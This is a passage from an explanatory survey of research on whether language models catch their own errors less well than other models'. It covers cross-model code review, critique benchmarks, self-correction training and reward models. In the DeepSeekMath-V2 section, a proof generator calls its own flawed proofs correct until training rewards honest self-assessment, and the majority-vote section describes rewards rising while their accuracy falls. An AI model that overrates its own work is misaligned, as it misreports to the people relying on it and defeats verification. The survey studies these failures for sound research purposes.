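Song also checked the idea against ReaLMistake, a public collection of errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B really made. Replacing one of the generator's two reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of wrong answers found by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The share rose for GPT-4's answers and fell for Llama's. False alarms also rose for GPT-4 and fell for Llama, so the reviewers may have differed mainly in how readily they reported an error. The result doesn't support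 a benefit on natural errors, but it doesn't overturn the main result either, because these are older models and the two same-model reviews differed only in the wording of the prompt.

### What happens when the models swap roles

If review works better when the reviewer is a different model, then it should help both when Claude reviews GPT and when GPT reviews Claude. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested every combination of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as drafter and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft and returned a final program, but could not run any code.

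| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after Claude's review | Passed after GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and repaired 3 failing ones. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. The prompt encouraged such changes because the reviewer had to return a whole program and did not have to decide first whether anything was wrong.

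GPT-5.5 also gained a lot from reviewing its own work, while Claude gained nothing. Xiang and colleagues think Claude may already have checked its drafts more thoroughly, since it spent 86 seconds on each problem and GPT-5.5 spent 38. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation for reasoning models.

Of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs, Claude repaired 26 (79%) and GPT-5.5 itself repaired 21 (64%). Of Claude's 10 failing programs, each model repaired 3 (30%). Averaged over the two writers, which cancels out differences in overall ability, the other model repaired 54% of failures and the writer repaired 47%. This 8-point difference is in the direction expected if models miss their own errors more often than other models' errors, but a single extra repair of one of Claude's programs would change it by 5 points. Repairing a program also takes more than noticing that it is wrong, and at least one repair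 only removed formatting that had prevented the program from running.

In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) found a similar reversal in voting. GPT-4o-mini answered each of 190 maths problems seven times, and the majority decided whether the result counted as right. Shu then replaced one of the seven votes with one from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The swap could change the result only when the vote was 4 to 3, and in those cases it raised accuracy by 24.2 points. Replacing the vote with another from GPT-4o-mini made no difference on average.

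That looks like clear evidence for using a different model. But DeepSeek was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 64%. When Shu reversed the roles, so that GPT-4o-mini supplied one vote among seven from DeepSeek, accuracy in the close cases fell by 11.2 points. (Shu counted votes only as right or wrong. When Shu counted the actual answers, as a real system would, this loss shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant.)

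Shu points out that an extra vote from the same model is, on average, as accurate as the existing votes, while a vote from a different model may be much more or less accurate. A test that compares the two therefore can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger one.

### What a fair test would need

To measure the effect of family alone, researchers would at least need to have two verifiers check the same generator's answers, one from the generator's family and one from another.

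The verifiers being compared should be equally able, and equal accuracy over a whole benchmark may not be enough, because an average can hide a weakness on the questions where a verifier matters. In one of Shu's programming experiments, two models from different companies each solved about 87% of the problems, but the outside model was right on only 36% of the close votes, compared with 57% for another attempt by the original model. There were only 14 such votes, so the difference is uncertain.

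A comparison of self-checking with checking by another family should give both the same number of model calls. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that using agreement among several models from other families to pick right answers worked better than using the generator on all seven of its benchmarks. *Beyond Self-Checking* describes a system in which nine leading models check one another, and its accuracy on a set of very hard expert questions was 7.4 points above that of the best single model. These results show that a group of models can be useful, but not how much of the benefit comes from having different families and how much from having more attempts.

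Repeat runs are needed for the same reason. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), two models from different families reviewed the same code, and each found problems that the other missed. The paper does not attribute this to the difference in family, because neither model was run twice to see how much its findings change by chance. The models also differed in other ways, since only one could run the code and one had twice the token budget of the other.

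Finally, the errors should be ones the generator made by accident. This rules out Song's main experiment and the comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, who used fixed claims. They found that pairing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted.

| Study | Equal ability | Equal number of calls | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
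| Tan and colleagues, comparison by size and series | Roughly, by model size | Yes | Yes |
| Song, main experiment | No | Yes | No |
| Song, check on ReaLMistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xiang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shu, maths | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shu, programming with matched models | On average, but not on close votes | Yes | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Partly, by statistical adjustment | Yes | Yes |

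Jin and colleagues come close to meeting all three conditions, and they found that models clearly missed their own errors more often than other models' errors. But they compared each model with all the others together, including relatives such as Gemma and MedGemma, so their result is about using a different model, not a different family. Tan and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of family. Their comparison, which used short science questions and a single generator, suggests that a verifier from a different series helps a little and a bigger verifier helps more.

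## How the source of the answers changes benchmark results and training

Suppose models A and B both write answers and check them. The table shows what share of wrong answers each model rejects.

| Verifier | Share of A's errors rejected | Share of B's errors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% |
| B | 70% | 60% |

When a benchmark uses a fixed pool of wrong answers from two models, the share each model wrote can change which one ranks higher as a verifier, even if the verifiers stay the same. In a hypothetical case, model A rejects 80% of model B's wrong answers and 50% of its own, while B rejects 70% of A's and 60% of its own. If A wrote 90% of the pool, B rejects 69% of it (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60%) and A rejects 53%, so B ranks first. If B wrote 90%, A rejects 77% and B rejects 61%, so A ranks first. With an even split, both reject 65%.

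A developer who generates answers with A or B should have the other model check them, whatever ranking the benchmark gives. The ranking can flip only because each verifier is better at catching one of the two sets of errors. If A were better on both, it would rank first in every pool, and only the size of its lead would change.

### CriticBench and its fixed pool

Early benchmarks for critique mostly used fixed pools of answers. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) collected about 3,800 answers to questions from 15 datasets, ranging from maths and programming to common sense. The answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and three sizes of Vicuna, a series that other developers built from Llama. Seventeen models then judged whether each answer was correct.

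The Llama and GPT models were therefore judging some of their own answers along with other models' answers, while models such as Mistral and Phi-2 were judging only other models' answers. A single score for each verifier does not separate how well it judges its own answers from how well it judges those of other models.

Lin and colleagues scored the verifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of rejected answers that really are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects). With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.0, but the models averaged 50.7, about the same as random guessing. Some verdicts also depended heavily on the prompt. About 52% of the answers were wrong, but Vicuna-13B rejected 22% of all the answers when asked for a verdict alone and under 5% when asked to analyse the answer first.

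The researchers also broke the results down by the source of the answers. Weaker models' answers were easier to judge. On a stronger model's own answers, some weaker verifiers scored nearly as well as that model, or better. This second finding is what one would expect if models have trouble with their own errors.

The first finding is less secure because F1 depends on how many of the answers are wrong. A verifier that rejects every answer has perfect recall, and its precision equals the generator's error rate, e, so its F1 is 2e ÷ (1 + e). That gives 79 for a generator that is wrong 65% of the time, roughly the error rate of the smallest Llama model, and 40 for one that is wrong 25% of the time, roughly that of GPT-4. Weak models' answers would therefore appear easier to judge even if the verifier rejected everything without checking it. Comparing two verifiers on the same generator's answers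 avoids this problem.

### RealCritic's two tests

A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *RealCritic*, graduate students reviewed 100 critiques that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for CriticBench problems. About 81% of the critiques gave the right verdict, but about a third of these were poor. For example, a critique might correctly call a solution wrong but blame a correct step.

*RealCritic* therefore scores a critique by the correction it leads to. The model criticises a solution step by step, then writes a corrected version, and succeeds if the final answer is right. It works on its own solution in the self-critique test, and in the cross-critique test on one of 2,093 solutions the researchers had already collected, about half of them wrong. Both tests cover five sets of maths problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science.

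| Model | Own first answers correct | Correct after self-critique | Correct after cross-critique (from about 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

The models rank differently on the two tests. Mistral Large is second in cross-critique but fourth in self-critique, behind both Qwen models. However, the Qwen models started with the best answers, and self-critique lowered the accuracy of both.

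Ranking the models by how much self-critique changed their accuracy is also unreliable, because a few datasets largely determine the averages. Qwen2.5-72B-Math lost the most, 5.1 points on average, but nearly all of that came from one set of science questions, where its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 50.7%. On the other seven sets, it lost an average of 0.7 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model, was the only one to improve, and its gain came from two sets where its first answers were far worse than any other model's. For example, it first scored 68.1% on an easy set of school science questions, while every other model scored at least 86.7%. On the other six sets, o1-mini lost an average of 2.9 points.

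*RealCritic* reports that cross-critique turned a wrong answer into a right one on 30% to 45% of questions in the easier sets, while self-critique usually did so on fewer than 5%. This gap isn't strong evidence that models miss their own errors, because both figures are shares of all questions and so depend on how many of the original answers were wrong. Half the answers in the cross-critique pool were wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B answered the grade-school maths problems itself, only 3.3% of its answers were wrong, so self-critique couldn't have corrected more than 3.3%.

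The models may also have made many of their corrections in the cross-critique test by solving the problems again. Four of the six models scored higher when answering the questions directly than when correcting supplied solutions, though for Llama the difference was only 0.2 points.

The cross-critique pool isn't fully separate from the models tested, either. The models that generated its answers included a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and when several models got a question wrong, the researchers kept the strongest model's answer. Many of the wrong answers probably came from one of the two Qwen models in the table or from a close relative, so cross-critique was partly self-critique for those two models.

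The mix of right and wrong answers also matters. In a separate test, the researchers gave three of the models only wrong solutions. Llama 3.1 70B corrected 41.5% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 39.7% and Qwen2.5-72B-Math 37.5%, the reverse of their order on the balanced pool. The gaps are only a few points, but a model that seldom changes answers would rank lower on this test because it gets no credit for leaving right answers unchanged.

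### Choosing a design

Researchers have mainly used four designs, and each leaves out something that a developer may need to know.

| Design | What researchers can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool | Which verifier does better on exactly the same answers, and whether a new version has improved | How a verifier handles its own errors, or those of a generator missing from the pool |
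| Self-checking only | How well a model filters its own answers | Whether another verifier would have caught more |
| Inserted errors | Whether a model catches a known mistake in a known place | How often it catches the mistakes it really makes |
| Full matrix, with every model checking every model's answers | Which verifier suits each generator, and how large the own-error excess is | What causes the excess |

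Inserted errors are the easiest to produce, but they can be a poor substitute for real ones. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B plant mistakes in correct solutions, then trained it on critiques of the results. Its average score on three critique tests fell from 53.0% before this training to 49.0% after it. The planted mistakes were simple and repetitive, mostly basic arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

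The full matrix gives the most information, because a researcher can calculate the result for any pool from it. Both rankings of A and B, for example, come from the same four numbers. But the number of pairings to test grows with the square of the number of models. Jin and colleagues tested 36 pairings for six models, and 21 models would require 441. A developer who has already chosen a generator needs only the part of the matrix for that generator's answers.

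Even a matrix goes out of date when a model changes. This is a serious problem for training, which changes the model constantly, but only a minor one for benchmarks.

### Why practice on old mistakes may not help with new ones

Training can help show why models miss their errors. If a model has the knowledge to catch an error but isn't in the habit of using it, practice at checking should help even if it teaches the model nothing new about the subject, whereas practice won't be enough if the model lacks that knowledge. Some evidence already points to habit. Tsui fine-tuned a model on reasoning that was mostly about subjects other than maths, and the model then corrected more inserted maths errors. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own code more accurately in a fresh context.

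However, a model trained on a fixed set of mistakes may start making different ones that the training didn't cover. Suppose a model leaves out the free pack in the razor question and is trained to correct "75 cents" until it no longer makes that mistake. It may now leave out the coupon instead and answer 50 cents.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues observed this problem in Google's Gemini models in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The models answered a question, were told there might be an error, and tried again. Without special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of competition maths problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, so it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

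One remedy tested, Pair-SFT, pairs the model's wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problems and fine-tunes the model to turn the wrong ones into the right ones. During this training, the model got better at correcting first attempts from the version before training, but worse at correcting its current ones. So even an earlier version's errors may differ too much from the model's current errors to train it to correct them. The current errors were probably not much harder overall, because training had hardly changed first-attempt accuracy (52.4%).

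Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. Fresh attempts alone weren't enough, since with ordinary reinforcement learning the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. SCoRe therefore begins with a stage that rewards good second attempts while holding the first attempts close to the original model's. In the next stage it trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

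reward for second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second attempts, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

The models took two programming tests, one in which they repaired faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, and one in which they revised their own programs.

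| Training | PaLM 2's programs correct after repair | Own programs correct at first | Own programs correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

SCoRe and Pair-SFT did almost equally well on PaLM 2's errors, but only SCoRe helped the model with its own. Testing only on PaLM 2's programs would not have revealed this difference. However, the source of the programs may not explain all of it. The PaLM 2 programs answer problems from the same collection that the researchers used for training, while the models' own programs answer problems from another. Pair-SFT may have worked less well on unfamiliar problems.

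On maths, SCoRe raised accuracy from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Before training, revision had lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, so the effect of revision improved by 15.6 points. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounted for 14.4 of those points, and correcting more wrong answers accounted for the other 1.2. After training, there were also fewer wrong first answers to correct, and the share the model corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. So on maths, the training mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. It still failed to correct most of its errors, perhaps because it didn't know how.

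### Practice on other models' answers

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B to critique solutions from seven other models and none of its own. They first had Qwen write critiques while giving it a correct solution alongside the one it was criticising. They kept only the critiques whose corrections passed a further check, then trained Qwen to write such critiques without the correct solution.

They tested the result with *RealCritic*. Accuracy after correction rose from 39.7% to 50.0% when all the supplied solutions were wrong, and from 57.7% to 62.1% when half were. It rose only from 61.7% to 62.9% on solutions by the original Qwen.

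The small gain on Qwen's own solutions is partly to be expected, because about 64% of them were already right, leaving 36% to correct. If training had helped as much with those errors as it did in the all-wrong pool, and hadn't affected the right answers, accuracy would have risen by about 3.7 points (0.36 × 10.3) instead of 1.2. The same calculation for the half-wrong pool predicts 5.2 points, close to the actual 4.4. So the training seems to have helped less with Qwen's own errors. However, those errors are all on questions Qwen had failed, and a correction counts only if it reaches the right answer, so the shortfall could come from missing knowledge or from a blind spot.

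The choice of outside model made little difference. With a smaller training set of 10,000 examples, Tang and colleagues tried taking all the solutions from one model at a time. Scores ranged from 55.9% to 56.5%, compared with 56.8% for a mixture. Three of the seven sources were small maths models from the Qwen series, and they worked about as well as the others. Mistakes from related models were apparently no better for training than mistakes from unrelated ones, though the test didn't include mistakes from the Qwen model being trained.

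### Practice on the model's own current answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to check only their own answers. At each step, the current model answered every maths question in a batch eight times, and a program marked the answers against a reference. The researchers then selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, asked the model to judge them, and rewarded it for correct verdicts but not for solving problems.

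The models nevertheless became better at solving them. The table compares the average results of this training and of ordinary training that rewards right answers, across six sets of maths problems. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Accuracy after training to solve | Accuracy after training to verify | Average length after training to solve | Average length after training to verify |
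|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 tokens | 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 tokens | 1,936 tokens |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 tokens | 1,152 tokens |

Training to solve did little for the models' accuracy at judging their own answers, but those answers changed as the models improved. As a fixed test, Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

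| Model | Verdicts correct before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to verify their own answers clearly helped the two smaller models judge another model's answers. For the largest model, training to verify was only 0.7 points better than training to solve, so the advantage may not extend to stronger models. The other model is also related to the models being trained, since DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model further, so these results don't show how well the skill would carry over to answers from a different family.

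The improvement could come from better checking, and a test with inserted errors supports this. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 put mistakes into the opening steps, and asked each model to continue. The model trained to verify recovered much more often than the one trained to solve, which did little better than the untrained model.

But the training leaves out many of the errors that a model is most likely to miss. Chen and colleagues discard any question that the model gets wrong on all eight attempts, because they think such questions are mostly beyond its ability. A question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of being discarded, and one that it never answers correctly is always discarded. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied would therefore never appear in the training. The models learn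 to recognise errors that they sometimes avoid, so their improvement doesn't show that training can teach them to recognise errors they always make.

### A generator that marks its own proofs

Mathematical proofs are harder to train on because they often have no final answer that a program can check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had scored as 0 (fundamentally flawed), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete). They then used the verifier's scores to train a proof generator.

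The generator could improve a proof when it received outside criticism. But when the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its ability to repair flaws suggests that it had at least some of the knowledge needed to find them. The role effect may also have made it more lenient, since it was assessing a proof it had written in the same turn.

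Shao and colleagues dealt with this by rewarding honest self-assessment. If the response follows the required format, then

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The verifier scores the proof and rates the quality of the self-assessment from 0 to 1. A generator that writes a worthless proof and gives it full marks receives 0. If it states that the proof is worthless and explains why, it can receive 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing flaws before it finishes.

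Human experts graded the resulting proofs for three competitions. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score that year was 90. These results took a lot of computation, including up to 64 checks of each proof by the same model that wrote it. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. At least on these 24 problems, the model checked its own proofs well.

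The reward is only as accurate as the verifier. Each generator starts as a copy of the current verifier, and later verifiers start from a version that combines the skills of writing and verifying proofs. If the generator and verifier both miss the same error, the verifier can give a wrong proof a score of 1, and the generator earns the full reward for calling it complete.

Repeated checking removes some of this risk. If one check has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 checks finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. At 1% per check, it is 47%, and at zero, more checks make no difference. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with repeated checks and labelled a proof complete when no check found a genuine flaw. A proof with a flaw that the verifier never detects would then enter its training data labelled complete. They found that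 the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, so such flaws were probably uncommon.

On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of maths, but its own verifier scored the answers. Errors that the verifier shares with the generator would raise DeepSeekMath-V2's score but not the others'. The expert-graded results are better evidence of how good the model is.

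### Whether the verifier should be a relative

Developers also train models with reward models, which give each answer a numerical score instead of a verdict. They usually make one by taking a language model and training it on pairs of answers in which one is better. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the first is better is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer then trains another model to write answers that score highly.

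In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 reward models on a fixed pool of answers to 1,865 prompts. Most of the answers came from 20 language models. For most prompts, the reward model had to give the highest score to the one good answer out of four. Benchmark scores predicted well how good a reward model would be at picking the best of several answers from a generator, but they predicted RLHF results less reliably. If the reward model did not come from the same lineage as the model being trained, RLHF results could be much worse, even when the reward model did well on the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

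The two uses may give different results because picking the best of several answers leaves the generator unchanged, while RLHF keeps pushing it towards whatever scores highly, including kinds of answer that the fixed pool doesn't contain. A related reward model may score these new answers more accurately because it is already fitted to the generator's style. But this finding is about the trained model's overall quality, so it doesn't show that a related reward model catches more of the generator's mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from the generator's own family helped less than those from other families, although differences in ability could explain part of that.

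Both effects could be real, and which matters more could change during training. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors, and 10 of them come from false beliefs it shares with a related verifier. The related verifier recognizes the generator's style and rejects 80% of the ordinary errors, but only 20% of the shared ones. An unrelated verifier rejects 65% of the ordinary errors and 60% of the shared ones. In each round, training removes the errors that the verifier rejects.

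| Errors remaining | With the related verifier | With the unrelated verifier |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 26 | 35.5 |
| After two rounds | 10 | 12.6 |
| After three rounds | 5.8 | 4.5 |

The related verifier is better at first, and would score 74% on the generator's original answers, compared with 64.5% for the other verifier. By the third round it is worse, and nearly 90% of the remaining errors are ones it shares with the generator. The example leaves out the new errors that real training can create, but it shows why a good score before training may not last.

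Some methods take the answers from the model being trained rather than from a related model. The model answers each question many times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a correct reward. This is possible when wrong answers differ from one another. For example, two of ten attempts might give the same wrong answer, while one is right and the other seven are wrong in seven different ways. The method then wrongly rewards two attempts and wrongly rejects one, but it correctly rejects seven. If eight of the ten give the same wrong answer, it wrongly rewards all eight.

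Training of this kind pushes a model towards its most common answers, which makes the second situation more likely over time. In one long run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. The method often helped on small sets of questions, but in large runs every reward of this type that one study examined eventually made the model worse.

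An outside check can prevent much of this damage, even if it covers only some of the answers. In one study, models trained on majority answers did about as well as models trained on the real answers when Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had confirmed the majority answers. In another, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random.

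These results suggest that a verifier's relation to the model it checks matters less than where it learned what counts as a right answer. Chen and colleagues' models checked themselves but learned from reference answers, and DeepSeek's first verifier learned from experts. Training could therefore contradict the models' mistaken beliefs, which it can't do when the model's own verdict is the only standard.

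Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on answers from the model being trained, at the start and end of training. To compare the effects of familiarity and shared mistakes directly, researchers could train two copies of a generator, one with a related verifier and one with an unrelated verifier that is equally accurate at the start. People would then mark the errors that remain.
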